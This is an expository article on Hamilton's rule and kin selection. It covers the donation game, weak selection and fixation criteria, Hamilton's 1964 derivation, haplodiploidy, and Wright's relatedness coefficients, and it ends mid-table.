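# Hamilton's rule and its extension to games in structured populations under weak selection

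## The problem of altruism and the terms needed to state the rule

Hamilton's rule is a condition, from evolutionary biology, under which natural selection favours an act that costs the individual performing it and helps another. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton published the theory behind it in a pair of papers in 1964. Under the rule, a helpful act spreads if

$$rb > c,$$

where $c$ is what the actor gives up, $b$ is what the recipient gains (both in units of reproduction), and $r$ is the relatedness between the two. Hamilton wrote mainly about relatives. Theorists have since carried the same reasoning over to games that individuals play with their neighbours in groups and on networks, mostly for behaviours that have only a small effect on reproduction. They still argue about how much of the rule is left once that restriction goes.

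The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* defines behavior as altruistic when it lowers the number of offspring an organism can expect to have and raises the number that others can expect. The definition doesn't depend on intentions, so it can apply to ants, which are a standard example. In ants, termites and some bees and wasps, workers give up their own reproduction to help others reproduce. *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality* recounts that Darwin worried about how any trait of a sterile worker could evolve, and supposed that selection must somehow act on the family or the group.

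Almost no mathematical model of selection in the early 1960s could explain such workers. Hamilton (1964) wrote in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* that nearly every existing model ruled out the evolution of traits that on average harm their bearers. If selection followed those models alone, he argued, species would show no social behaviour beyond mating and parental care.

### Why cooperators lose when partners meet at random

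An allele is a version of a gene. We consider a population with two alleles of a gene, one that makes its carriers help and one that does not. We call carriers of the first cooperators and carriers of the second defectors, and we write $x$ for the fraction of cooperators. We assume that each individual carries one copy of the gene, as bacteria do, rather than two, as most animals do, because this shortens the arithmetic.

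Fitness is the expected number of offspring. Hamilton counted offspring that reach adulthood. He gave every individual a baseline fitness of 1, then added the effects of its own genes and of its neighbours' behaviour. Because fitness is an expectation, a cooperator killed by lightning had the same fitness as one that was not. Where generations overlap, fitness must also include survival. *A mathematical formalism for natural selection with arbitrary spatial and genetic structure* (Allen and McAvoy, 2018) therefore defines the fitness of an allele copy as the reproductive value of the place it occupies, if it survives the time step, plus the reproductive values of the places its new copies take. Reproductive value is the contribution a place is expected to make to the future gene pool when neither allele has an advantage, so a sterile worker's place has a value of zero.

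The simplest model of help is the donation game. Two individuals meet; a cooperator pays $c$ to give its partner $b$, and a defector does nothing. With $b > c > 0$, the payoffs to the individual named on the left are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | $b - c$ | $-c$ |
| Defector | $b$ | $0$ |

Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2013), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, use the same table and call the game the additive prisoner's dilemma. "Additive" means the effect of one individual's act does not depend on what the other does. In each column, the cooperator's payoff is exactly $c$ lower than the defector's.

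When partners meet at random, everyone's partner is a cooperator with probability $x$, so a cooperator gets $xb - c$ on average and a defector gets $xb$. The difference is $-c$ for any $x$ and however large the benefit $b$, because defectors receive as much help as cooperators do. Cooperators therefore have fewer offspring than defectors whether they are rare or common, and their share shrinks until none are left.

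As cooperators decline, the average payoff in the population, $x(b - c)$, falls to zero. Everyone ends up worse off than in a population of cooperators, but this does not stop the decline. One old response is that groups with many altruists might outlast groups of selfish individuals, an idea the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses under levels of selection. This response assumes that the population is divided into groups, some with more altruists than others, and in such a population partners no longer meet at random.

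### What changes when carriers meet carriers

Write $P(C|C)$ for the chance that a cooperator's partner cooperates, and $P(C|D)$ for the chance that a defector's partner does. The average payoffs become $b\,P(C|C) - c$ for cooperators and $b\,P(C|D)$ for defectors, so cooperators come out ahead when

$$b\,[P(C|C) - P(C|D)] > c.$$

The bracketed term is the relatedness $r$, the probability that a carrier's partner carries the allele minus the probability that a non-carrier's partner does. With more than two types, $r$ is a ratio of a covariance to a variance, which reduces to this difference when there are only two. Hamilton derived the inequality differently, by adding up each actor's effects on its relatives.

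For example, suppose each individual inherits its one copy of the gene from one of two parents, chosen at random, and plays the donation game with a full sibling. Half the time, both siblings inherit the same parent's allele, so they match. Otherwise their copies come from different parents, who paired up at random, so the sibling is a cooperator with probability $x$. Therefore $P(C|C) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 x$ and $P(C|D) = \tfrac12 x$, which gives $r = \tfrac12$ at every $x$. Suppose also that the young of all families then mix, so that siblings compete with each other no more than with strangers.

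Let $c = 1$ and let a tenth of the population cooperate. A cooperator's sibling cooperates 55% of the time, and a defector's 5% of the time. If $b = 1.5$, cooperators have an average payoff of $0.825 - 1 = -0.175$ and defectors $0.075$, so the allele for cooperation declines, as the rule predicts when $rb = 0.75$ is less than $c$. If $b = 3$, cooperators average $0.65$ and defectors $0.15$, so the allele spreads, and $rb = 1.5$ exceeds $c$. The break-even benefit is 2, which matches Hamilton's conclusion that the benefit to a sibling must average at least twice the altruist's loss. He put the multiple at four for half-siblings and eight for first cousins.

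The payoffs in the losing and winning cases differ only in the size of $b$. Even with $b = 3$, an individual would do better by defecting against any given partner, but cooperators win because, on average, their partners cooperate more often than defectors' partners do.

In his companion paper, *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, Hamilton expressed the same condition in terms of gene copies. An altruist must confer more than $1/r$ units of fitness for each unit it loses, or the population loses more copies of the allele than it gains.

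Shared parents are only one way to get $P(C|C)$ above $P(C|D)$. *Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality* repeats a summary by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which the familiar explanations of altruism are all different ways of making like accompany like. This sorting usually comes from population structure, the pattern of who interacts with whom and whose offspring end up where. A population may consist of families whose members help one another, or of groups with little migration between them, so that group members tend to share recent ancestors. It may also be a network, in which each individual occupies a node, plays with the individuals it is linked to, and leaves offspring in neighbouring nodes, so that cooperators end up in clusters. Hamilton had already identified "viscous" populations, his term for those where organisms stay near their birthplace,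 as likely places to find generous behaviour.

In viscous populations and on networks, the neighbours that a cooperator helps may also compete with it or its offspring for the next vacant place. A positive $r$ between neighbours therefore does not guarantee that selection favours helping them, and anyone applying the rule has to account for that competition too.

### Weak selection and the chance of taking over

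Weak selection is the limit in which the trait under study makes only a small difference to reproduction. In a game, the selection strength $\delta$ scales how much payoffs change reproduction, and weak-selection results hold for $\delta$ close to zero. The term "weak selection" covers two assumptions, that payoffs have small effects or that the trait itself differs only slightly, and a result that holds under one may fail under the other.

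When selection is weak and the population is finite, chance strongly affects which allele spreads. A slightly advantageous cooperator allele may still vanish because its first carrier happens to die young. Theorists therefore use the fixation probability, the chance that one mutant's descendants take over the whole population. Without further mutation, one of the two alleles always takes over eventually.

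The benchmark is a neutral mutant, whose allele does not affect fitness. If $N$ individuals are alive now, every copy of this gene in the population will eventually descend from just one of them. A neutral mutant placed at random has a $1/N$ chance of being that individual.

The phrase "placed at random" matters because a neutral mutant's chance of taking over can depend on where it starts. Maciejewski and colleagues show this for a star, a network with one hub linked to several outer nodes, when individuals update by imitating a neighbour. With four outer nodes, a neutral mutant takes over with probability 1/2 if it starts in the hub and 1/8 if it starts in an outer node. The average over the five positions is 1/5, as expected. Allen and McAvoy instead weight each position by how often its occupant is replaced, because new mutations arise in newborns. On a star, this can give a different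 average from weighting all positions equally.

Thomson, Priego Espinosa and colleagues (2024), in *Linked selection and the evolution of altruism in family‐structured populations*, simulated altruism between siblings in a sexual population of about 1,000 adults with two gene copies each. Every pair of parents had four young, and two of the four met in an interaction where helping lowered the helper's survival probability by $c = 0.1$. With $r = \tfrac12$, the rule puts the break-even benefit at $b = 0.2$. They inserted one copy of the altruistic allele among roughly 6,000 gene copies (parents and young together), so a neutral allele would have taken over in about one run out of 6,000, and they ran each setting a million times. The altruistic allele took over more often than a neutral one would when the benefit was above 0.2, and less often when it was below. At a benefit of 0.19, $rb$ is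 only 0.005 less than $c$, but such a small difference can decide the outcome over hundreds of generations. The allele never took over at this benefit, except in runs where mildly harmful mutations nearby on the chromosome weakened selection, whereas a neutral allele would have taken over about 167 times.

### Three meanings of "selection favours cooperation"

Authors use this phrase for different things, and it is easy to read a result about one as a result about another.

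Saying that selection favors cooperation sometimes means that the frequency of cooperators can be expected to rise over one generation. Allen and McAvoy compute this as the expected births minus expected deaths, summed over all copies of the allele. The result applies only to a particular state of the population, defined by which individuals are cooperators now and where they are. The most general version of Hamilton's rule, which obtains $b$ and $c$ by fitting a straight line to data on offspring numbers, is a statement of this kind. In *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (2025), Allen points out that its inequality holds exactly when the trait increases over the generation in question, which is already known from the data used to fit the line.

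Much of the work on networks instead uses the neutral benchmark, under which selection favours cooperation if a lone cooperator's fixation probability, $\rho_C$, exceeds $1/N$. *Public goods games on any population structure* adopts this definition. Under weak selection, $\rho_C$ is $1/N$ plus $\delta$ times a term that usually rises with $b$ and falls with $c$, so selection favours cooperation when that term is positive. *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026) still uses this approach.

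*Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* and *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* instead compare $\rho_C$ with $\rho_D$, the chance that a lone defector takes over a population of cooperators. If mutations are rare, the population stays for long periods with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting, and occasionally switches between the two. If both kinds of mutant also arise equally often, $\rho_C > \rho_D$ means that the population spends more time cooperating than defecting in the long run.

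For the donation game under weak selection, the two fixation criteria agree. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016) gives a single condition under which $\rho_C$ is above $1/N$ and $\rho_D$ is below it. The one-generation criterion also agrees, but only when averaged over states. Allen and McAvoy prove that $\rho_C > \rho_D$ exactly when the expected one-step change is positive on average over the mixed states that the population passes through when mutation is very rare. Observing one increase from a single state is not enough to establish that $\rho_C > \rho_D$.

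When payoffs are not additive, all three can differ in a single population. One example is a donation game in a large population with random partners, where $c = 1$ and each player gets an added bonus $d = 2.5$ when both cooperate. If a fraction $x$ of the population cooperates, a cooperator's average advantage over a defector is $xd - c = 2.5x - 1$, which is negative below $x = 0.4$ and positive above it.

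- Over one generation, cooperators decline if they start at 20% of the population and increase if they start at 60%.
- A lone cooperator does worse than a neutral mutant, so $\rho_C < 1/N$. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) gives the test for games of this type under weak selection, the "one-third rule": $\rho_C$ exceeds $1/N$ only if the tipping point lies below 1/3.
- A lone defector does worse still, so $\rho_C > \rho_D$. For that comparison the tipping point only has to lie below 1/2.

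Depending on the criterion, selection here favours cooperation, does not favour it, or favours it only from some starting points. *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* uses "bi-stability" for the case where a lone mutant of either type has a fixation probability below $1/N$, and "instability" for the case where both probabilities exceed $1/N$. According to *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations*, the one-third rule requires taking the limit of weak selection before that of a large population, and a similar rule may not hold if population size fluctuates.

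Uneven networks add a difficulty even when payoffs are additive. In the star model of Maciejewski and colleagues, when individuals sum their payoffs over all their interactions, the hub of a large all-cooperator star earns so much that its neighbours nearly always copy it. More copying produces more copying errors, so defectors arise by error there about twice as often as cooperators arise in an all-defector star. Comparing $\rho_C$ with $\rho_D$ is then not enough to find where the population spends its time, because each has to be multiplied by the rate at which its mutants appear. A claim that selection favours cooperation therefore has to specify which measure it uses. *Inclusive fitness in finite populations* (2016) reviews how uneven structure and synergy, the extra payoff from joint cooperation, complicate the relations between these measures.

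Someone who wants to know whether cooperation will spread in a given population therefore has to:

1. choose the criterion, and the way mutants arise if it involves fixation;
2. measure relatedness between actors and recipients;
3. express cost and benefit as effects on fitness;
4. check that selection is weak, and in which sense;
5. count the competition between neighbours that the help brings about;
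6. on a network, calculate the benefit-to-cost ratio above which selection favours cooperation;
7. correct for payoffs that do not add, in pairs or in larger groups;
8. test the prediction against what the population does.

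## How Hamilton derived the rule in 1964

### Fisher, Haldane and the 1963 letter

Darwin did not quantify his idea that selection acts on the family. Ronald Fisher, a founder of mathematical population genetics, added some arithmetic in 1930 to explain how insects could evolve to be distasteful. A larva that a bird has tasted will probably die, so it is hard to see what the larva gains by tasting worse than average. Fisher's answer, quoted in Frank (2013), *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory*, was that where larvae live in clusters, the bird goes on to avoid the victim's neighbours, which are probably its siblings. He reckoned that protecting a sibling counts half as much as protecting the larva itself, but that the protection covers a whole brood, which may be large.

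J. B. S. Haldane, another founder of the field, came closer in 1955. He imagined a rare gene that makes its carrier jump into a river to save a child, at a one-in-ten risk of drowning. A carrier's own child, brother or sister has a 50% chance of carrying the gene too, so rescuers save five copies of the gene for each one they lose. For a nephew the ratio is two and a half to one, for a first cousin the advantage is very slight, and for a first cousin once removed the gene probably loses. He added that such genes could spread only in small populations, where most children are near relatives of the rescuer. *Haldane on kin selection, 1955*, which reprints the passage, points out a problem with this claim. Saving a random member of a small population doesn't make the gene more common within that population. It can only help that population outgrow others, which is closer to group selection.

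The better-known version is a pub story, which is weaker evidence of what Haldane understood than the printed passage of 1955. Birch (2017) recounts in *The philosophy of social evolution part 2* that Haldane spent some minutes calculating on an envelope in the Orange Tree in London, then announced that he would lay down his life for eight cousins or two brothers. The story comes from his student John Maynard Smith, and others have disputed it. In an interview for Web of Stories, Maynard Smith placed the remark somewhere between 1956 and 1958, could not remember whether Haldane had said eight cousins or ten, and thought that Hamilton had for a time not believed the story.

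Hamilton first stated the rule in a three-page letter, *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior* (Hamilton, 1963). Gardner (2015) recounts that he sent it to *The American Naturalist* after a suggestion that he try a psychological or sociological journal. Hamilton considered a gene G that causes altruism and an alternative g that does nothing. He argued that G spreads if the behaviour, on average, adds to the gene pool a batch of genes in which G is more concentrated than it already is there. Helping a random neighbour cannot do this, but helping a relative can, if the benefit is large enough. The letter gives the condition without deriving it.

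The derivation was in a longer manuscript that Maynard Smith refereed for the *Journal of Theoretical Biology*. He recalled advising the journal that people would notice the work if Hamilton split it into a mathematical paper and one on natural history. Hamilton did so, and partly blamed Maynard Smith for the delay.

### The model, step by step

Hamilton modeled an organism that carries two copies of each gene and reproduces once, at the end of a fixed period. He considered a single locus, a position on the chromosome where different alleles can occur. For each genotype at that locus, he listed the average effects an individual has on its own fitness and on that of relatives such as sisters and cousins.

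He then needed a weight for each relative, and took Sewall Wright's coefficient of relationship. Two gene copies are identical by descent if both are replicas of the same copy in a shared ancestor. Let $m_2$ be the chance that both of a relative's copies are identical by descent with the actor's, and $m_1$ the chance that exactly one is. The expected fraction of shared copies is

$$r = m_2 + \tfrac12 m_1.$$

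For full siblings, $m_2 = \tfrac14$ and $m_1 = \tfrac12$, so $r = \tfrac12$. A parent and child always share exactly one copy, which also gives $r = \tfrac12$.

Hamilton's main step was to split each effect on reproduction into two parts. Suppose an actor raises a relative's reproduction by an amount $e$. On average, $re$ of the increase goes to replicas of the actor's own genes and $(1-r)e$ goes to other genes. These other genes are an average sample of the gene pool, so extra copies of them do not change gene frequencies. Hamilton called the sum of the first parts, over all relatives and the actor itself (with $r = 1$), the inclusive fitness effect, and the sum of the second parts the diluting effect.

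Adding this up over the population gives the change in an allele's frequency $x$ over one generation:

$$\Delta x = x\,\frac{R_A - \bar R}{\bar R + \bar S}.$$

Here $R_A$ is the average inclusive fitness (1 plus the inclusive fitness effect) associated with the allele, $\bar R$ is the average for the whole population, and $\bar S$ is the average diluting effect. The denominator is mean fitness, which is positive, so the allele spreads exactly when $R_A$ exceeds $\bar R$, and dilution changes only how fast it spreads. Selection on help is slow even without dilution. For example, a gene that gives an advantage to its carriers' siblings spreads half as fast as one that gives the same advantage to the carriers themselves.

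Hamilton also proved from this equation that mean inclusive fitness rises in every generation, provided that individuals only ever benefit their neighbours, however much this lowers their own fitness. Ordinary mean fitness rises in the same way in the older models without social behaviour. Where individuals harm their neighbours, he could show only that selection pushes towards higher mean inclusive fitness, because a generation's change may overshoot and leave it lower than before.

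### The rule in Hamilton's form

An altruistic act has an inclusive fitness effect of $rb - c$. Hamilton preferred to work with the ratio of gain to loss, $k = b/c$, so that the condition for the gene to spread becomes

$$k > \frac1r.$$

Hamilton's 1963 letter defines $k$ by a gain to the relative that is "k-times the loss to the altruist". The first 1964 paper writes the condition as $-k > 1/r$ because Hamilton gave gains and losses opposite signs there. The second paper returns to $k > 1/r$. To illustrate the rule, Hamilton imagined a world in which nobody would die for a single relative, but anyone would die to save three brothers.

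If an act helps several relatives, $r$ is their average relatedness, weighted by how much of the benefit each one gets. Suppose an act gives 3 units to a brother and 3 to a first cousin. The average is $(3 \times \tfrac12 + 3 \times \tfrac18)/6 = \tfrac{5}{16}$, so selection favors the act if the total gain is more than 3.2 times the actor's loss. The total gain here is 6 units, so the actor must lose less than 1.875 units.

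The same reasoning implies a limit on selfishness. An individual that takes from a full sibling increases its inclusive fitness only if it can use more than half of what it takes.

### What the derivation assumes

- Effects add. Hamilton assumed that the size of an effect depends neither on the recipient's genotype nor on its condition at the time. This is what allows him to credit each effect to one actor and multiply it by $r$. If a second helper's contribution is worth more or less than the first's, no single $b$ belongs to either. Hamilton himself doubted the assumption for contests over food or territory, where the outcome depends on the strength of both parties.
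- Mating is random. This lets him calculate the frequency of each genotype from the frequencies of the alleles. It also rules out inbreeding, under which Wright's coefficient no longer equals the expected fraction of shared copies.
- Generations do not overlap. All the effects of an act then fall within one round of reproduction and can go into one sum. An animal that helps its mother to breed again next year is outside the model.
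- Selective effects are small. A pedigree gives the right chance of sharing a gene only if selection has not been changing that gene's frequency. Hamilton expected distant descendants to carry a steadily spreading gene more often than the pedigree implies. He admitted that he had not managed to work out how large the resulting error was.

The model also fails for a new mutation, since a mutant's siblings may not carry it. Hamilton thought this was only a slight obstacle to the evolution of helping, and that a mutation would overcome it by recurring.

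Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, judges that the assumptions behind inclusive fitness are unlikely to hold exactly in any real population. They hold approximately under one kind of weak selection, which Hamilton had separate reasons to think was responsible for complex adaptations. That is a reasonable defence of the rule as an account of how elaborate social behaviour evolves in small steps, but it doesn't cover a single mutation of large effect.

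### Two ways of counting, and how to count twice

Hamilton described two ways to measure fitness. Neighbour-modulated fitness is the number of offspring an individual has, including any due to help from others. Inclusive fitness excludes the offspring due to help from others and adds the extra offspring that others have because of the individual's help, weighted by $r$.

He developed the second, inclusive fitness, because he found the first "rather unwieldy". Calculating how much help an individual receives requires knowing which genotypes its relatives are likely to have, and that depends on allele frequencies and on $m_1$ and $m_2$ separately. Inclusive fitness requires only $r$. Kramer and Meunier (2016), in *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, add that biologists like inclusive fitness because an individual can control what it does to others, so it makes sense to ask whether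 animals behave as if they were maximising it.

The earlier sibling example in which cooperation loses shows that the two accounts agree. In that example, $c = 1$, $b = 1.5$ and a tenth of the population cooperates. A cooperator's sibling cooperates 55% of the time, and a defector's sibling 5%.

| Account | Cooperator | Defector | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour-modulated (help received) | $-1 + 0.55 \times 1.5 = -0.175$ | $0.05 \times 1.5 = 0.075$ | $-0.25$ |
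| Inclusive (help given) | $-1 + 0.5 \times 1.5 = -0.25$ | $0$ | $-0.25$ |
| Both at once (wrong) | $-0.175 + 0.75 = 0.575$ | $0.075$ | $+0.5$ |

With a baseline fitness of 1, either of the first two accounts has cooperators falling from 10% of the population to about 7.9% in one generation. (A cost of 1 is hardly a small effect, but in this example $r$ is exactly ½ however strong selection is.)

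The third row counts both the offspring a cooperator owes to its sibling's help and the sibling's offspring that it helped to produce. This counts the effect of each act twice, once for the actor and once for the recipient, so the allele seems to spread when it actually declines. In general the mistake turns $\tfrac12 b - c$ into $b - c$, so selection appears to favor altruism between siblings whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, trace this version of inclusive fitness to E. O. Wilson's *Sociobiology* of 1975.

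The error is easy to make in a verbal argument. Levin, Caro and colleagues (2019), in *Honest signaling and the double counting of inclusive fitness*, discuss nestlings that beg for more food than they need, which leaves their parents less for later broods. A nestling that begs less saves each parent some amount $B$. This is worth $2B \times \tfrac12 = B$ to the nestling if the parents stay together, and $2B \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac12 B$ if they part, so separation should make nestlings greedier. Two other biologists had argued that separation should make no difference, because two future broods of half-siblings are worth as much as one of full siblings, but a nestling that begs less does not produce two whole broods. Across 60 bird species, Caro and others had found less honest begging where parents were more likely to separate or die.

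Hamilton tried to prevent double counting in his verbal definition, which takes an individual's own fitness, removes "all components" that come from its social surroundings, and then adds its weighted effects on others. Biologists still argue about the removal step. In 2019 Fromhage and Jennions proposed dropping it; the University of Jyväskylä's *Organisms aim to maximise inclusive fitness in order to pass genes* summarises their case for keeping all the effects of the social environment. They and their colleagues later pointed to termite queens, which cannot breed without workers. Removing every offspring that depended on help would leave a queen with none, so selection would seem never to favour becoming a queen.

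Wild and West reply that one should remove only the effects of differences between an individual's social surroundings and the population average. Ordinary help from workers therefore still counts. A queen who swapped roles with a worker would lose $f$ offspring and gain only $rf$ through the worker, so it is better to be the queen. They also show that the rival measure predicts correctly only after a correction that removes the double-counted benefits.

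Wild and West's biological argument is convincing, but their version is a generous reading of Hamilton's sentence, which does say "all components". Levin and Grafen (2021), in *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness*, measure costs and benefits against the usual behaviour in the population instead of against no social behaviour, and openly call this a correction to his wording. The dispute matters little for predicting whether an allele will spread, because the corrected rival measure and inclusive fitness agree in the cases that Wild and West work through. The remaining disagreement is over which quantity animals seem designed to maximise.

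### What the second paper did with the rule

The second 1964 paper begins with a generalisation that Hamilton called unrigorous, that in each kind of situation an individual will seem to value its neighbours' fitness against its own according to their relatedness. He had no model for species with overlapping generations, but he extended the generalisation to them, arguing that genes are diluted from relative to relative in the same way.

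Some of his examples concern help that barely reduces the helper's fitness. Grooming takes a monkey very little effort and rids its companion of parasites that the companion cannot reach, so even a low $r$ should be enough. Alarm calls are similar. Hamilton guessed the value of $k$ in both cases.

His cases of animals distinguishing relatives from strangers are stronger evidence, because the theory suggests when the ability should appear. Herring gulls accept strange chicks for the first two or three days after hatching and drive them away by the end of the first week, at about the age when chicks begin to wander between nests. Noddies, terns that nest in trees, never learn to recognise their young, while ground-nesting sooty terns learn to within four days. Hamilton also listed observations that went against his theory, such as that emperor penguins that have lost a chick are eager to foster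 another's.

### Sisters in ants, bees and wasps

The application that became famous concerns the Hymenoptera, the insect order of ants, bees and wasps. Females develop from fertilised eggs and have two sets of chromosomes. Males develop from unfertilised eggs and have one, a system known as haplodiploidy. A male has only one set to pass on, so all his daughters get the same genes from him. From their mother, two sisters share half. If she mated with one male, their relatedness is

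$$r = \tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac34,$$

while a mother's relatedness to her daughter is the usual ½. Other things being equal, a young female does better by rearing a sister than by rearing a daughter. Hamilton suggested that this was why social life had evolved several times in the group. He expected females to leave and found new nests once adding a sister to the old one became one and a half times as hard as producing a first daughter in a new one.

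The idea also seemed to explain why males do no work, since a male is no more closely related to his sisters than to his daughters. Hamilton conceded, however, that males of the solitary species don't care for young either, and that this alone might explain why males in colonies don't work. He also saw that the argument depends on how often queens mate. If $n$ males father equal shares of the daughters, average relatedness between sisters is $\tfrac12(\tfrac12 + \tfrac1n)$. This is ½ with two fathers and 5/16 with eight, the number one study had estimated for honeybees. He thought that more than two fathers should prevent worker behaviour from getting started, though it might persist once colony life was well established.

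Robert Trivers and Hope Hare found a more basic problem in the 1970s, which *Extended haplodiploidy hypothesis* (Rautiala, Helanterä and Puurtinen, 2019) sets out. A female's relatedness to her brother is only ¼, so in a colony that rears equal numbers of each sex, her average relatedness to a sibling is ½, the same as to a daughter. She could do better by helping only sisters, but if helpers do that, the population shifts towards three females for every male. A male's expected genetic contribution relative to a female's is then three times what it is at an even ratio, which exactly makes up for a brother's lower relatedness. Brothers, sisters and the helper's own offspring become equally valuable to her, and the advantage of helping seems to vanish.

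The natural history also counts against the hypothesis. According to *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* (2015), societies with non-reproductive workers have evolved roughly 10 to 20 times, about half of them in species where both sexes have two sets of chromosomes, such as termites and naked mole rats. Those species did not need a relatedness of ¾. If parents mate for life, a full sibling has the same relatedness as an offspring, ½, so ecological conditions can make staying at home the better option (*Extraordinary siblings*, 2025). According to *Gene dynamics of haplodiploidy favor eusociality in the Hymenoptera* (2022), hymenopteran helpers may be female only because mothers already did the caring.

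Rautiala and colleagues have rescued part of Hamilton's argument. Critics had considered relatedness but overlooked how many offspring a helper gives up. In a population of constant size, a female leaves two offspring on average when half of all young are female, but only 4/3 when three quarters are, because more females share the same total. She then gives up less by not reproducing. A haplodiploid female gains by helping if she rears more than 4/3 siblings, whereas a diploid female has to rear more than two. The objection in the 2022 paper is that this assumes helpers are already shifting the sex ratio. That seems right, so the advantage can explain why helping spreads further in the Hymenoptera more easily than it can explain how helping began.

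The failure of the original version doesn't imply that inclusive fitness failed too, though some people thought it did. Trivers and Hare reached their objection by applying Hamilton's own method more carefully, to brothers as well as sisters.

### Populations that stay put

In viscous populations, where animals stay close to where they were born, neighbours tend to be relatives even without any special genetics. In the first paper Hamilton expected helping to be most common and most developed in the species with the most viscous populations, and unrestrained competition to be typical of species that mix freely. He called this only a rough qualitative indication, since animals that stay put are unlikely to mate at random. Later theorists found that competition between the same neighbours can cancel the advantage of helping.

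Wright's pedigree coefficient is also harder to apply in viscous populations, where neighbours may share many distant ancestors that a short family tree would not show. According to Frank, Hamilton took up an equation by George Price in 1970 and replaced Wright's coefficient with a regression of the recipient's genotype on the actor's, which can be calculated without knowing the family tree.

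## Measuring relatedness

Wright devised his coefficient of relationship in 1922 for livestock breeders, who often mated related cattle and needed to measure how closely related the animals were. Hamilton borrowed it and later replaced it with a regression coefficient. The two usually agree closely, but they differ in populations that are inbred, small or sorted by something other than family. In those populations, Hamilton's rule requires the regression coefficient.

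### Counting paths through a pedigree

Wright, in *Coefficients of Inbreeding and Relationship*, defined relatedness as the correlation between two individuals' genotypes and showed how to calculate it from a family tree. One finds every route that runs from the first individual up to a common ancestor and down to the second without passing through anyone twice. Each link between parent and offspring halves a route's contribution, so a route with $L$ links adds $(\tfrac12)^L$:

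$$r = \sum_{\text{routes}} \left(\tfrac12\right)^{L}.$$

| Pair | Routes | $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Full siblings | 2 (one through each parent), 2 links each | $2 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac12$ |
| Half-siblings | 1, with 2 links | $\tfrac14$ |
| First cousins | 2 (one through each shared grandparent), 4 links each | $2 \times \tfrac1{16} = \tfrac18$ |
| Double first cousins (all four grandparents shared) | 4, with 4 links each | $4 \times \tfrac1{16} = \tfrac14$ |

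This short formula assumes that nobody involved is inbred. Wright's full version multiplies each route by $1 + f_A$, where $f_A$ is the common ancestor's inbreeding coefficient (the correlation between the egg and sperm that formed it). It then divides the total by $\sqrt{(1+f_B)(1+f_C)}$, where $B$ and $C$ are the two individuals being compared. One of his examples was a bull called Comet. Comet's father had mated with his own mother, and their daughter was Comet's mother. Comet's inbreeding coefficient was 0.469, and tracing the pedigree back to the start of the herd book raised it only to 0.471, so a few generations of records are enough if the matings between relatives are recent.

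The $r$ in Hamilton's rule can depend on which relative is helping, whereas a correlation is the same in both directions. Suppose a brother and sister have a son, and the brother also has a daughter with an unrelated female. The two offspring are connected by one route of two links, through their father, and two routes of four links, through the grandparents, which gives $\tfrac14 + \tfrac{2}{16} = \tfrac38$. The son's inbreeding coefficient is $\tfrac14$, so Wright's correlation is $0.375/\sqrt{1.25} = 0.335$. The correct $r$ is $0.375/1.25 = 0.30$ if the son helps the daughter and 0.375 if she helps him. His $r$ is lower because his two gene copies are more alike than usual, which gives his own offspring more weight relative to hers.

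Path counting is the right method when the family tree is known, its founders were unrelated, and selection on the gene is slow.

### Identity by descent and Washburn's objection

Every pedigree stops somewhere, and its earliest individuals count as unrelated because the records end there. The French mathematician Gustave Malécot made this assumption explicit in 1948. *Inbreeding and Relatedness* (Weir and Goudet, 2022) defines two copies of a gene as identical by descent if they descend from the same copy in a chosen reference population. Different copies within that population do not count as identical. Identity by descent therefore depends on the reference population. If that population is far enough back, most copies of a gene in a species are identical by descent.

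Members of a species share more than 99% of their genes, which seems to make $r$ close to 1 for everybody. The American anthropologist Sherwood Washburn raised a version of this problem in a 1978 critique of sociobiology, asking why selection doesn't favour helping all members of a species equally. Counting only genes that are identical by descent, a common reply, doesn't solve the problem because selection cannot distinguish a copy inherited from a recent ancestor from an identical copy with a different history.

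The better reply is that genes everyone shares do not affect which allele spreads. What matters is how much likelier a recipient is than a random member of the population to share the actor's gene. For individuals with one copy of each gene,

$$r = \frac{G - \bar G}{1 - \bar G},$$

where $G$ is the probability that the actor's copy and the recipient's are identical, and $\bar G$ is the same probability for the actor and a random member of the population.

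Suppose siblings each inherit their single gene copy from one of two parents. If the reference population is the parents' generation, and it is large, then $G = \tfrac12$ for siblings and $\bar G = 0$, so $r = \tfrac12$. If the reference population is instead far enough back that any two copies in the parents' generation are identical with probability 0.99, siblings match with probability $G = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.99 = 0.995$ and strangers with probability $\bar G = 0.99$. The formula then gives $r = (0.995 - 0.99)/(1 - 0.99) = \tfrac12$ again. Strangers have $r = 0$ in both cases.

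Richard Dawkins answered Washburn in 1979 by imagining a gene for helping everyone competing with a gene for helping only kin. In a population whose members help everyone, the kin-helping gene will spread, because indiscriminate helpers benefit carriers of both genes in proportion to their numbers, while kin-helpers disproportionately benefit other kin-helpers.

Theorists use identity by descent when ancestry is too complex for a pedigree but follows known rules, as in models of networks or of groups with little migration. They trace ancestral lines backwards and calculate $G$ and $\bar G$ as if the allele had no effect on fitness, so the result is reliable only under weak selection.

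### The regression coefficient

Pedigrees and identity by descent predict from ancestry how similar two individuals should be. The regression coefficient measures how similar they are. Let $p$ be an individual's type, 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector, and let $q$ be its partner's type. (For animals with two copies of each gene, $p$ and $q$ are the fraction of copies that are the cooperative allele: 0, ½ or 1.) Then

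$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,q)}{\mathrm{Var}(p)}.$$

Suppose 20% of a population cooperate, 60% of cooperators' partners cooperate, and 10% of defectors' partners do. In a population of 100, the individuals divide up as follows:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 12 | 8 | 20 |
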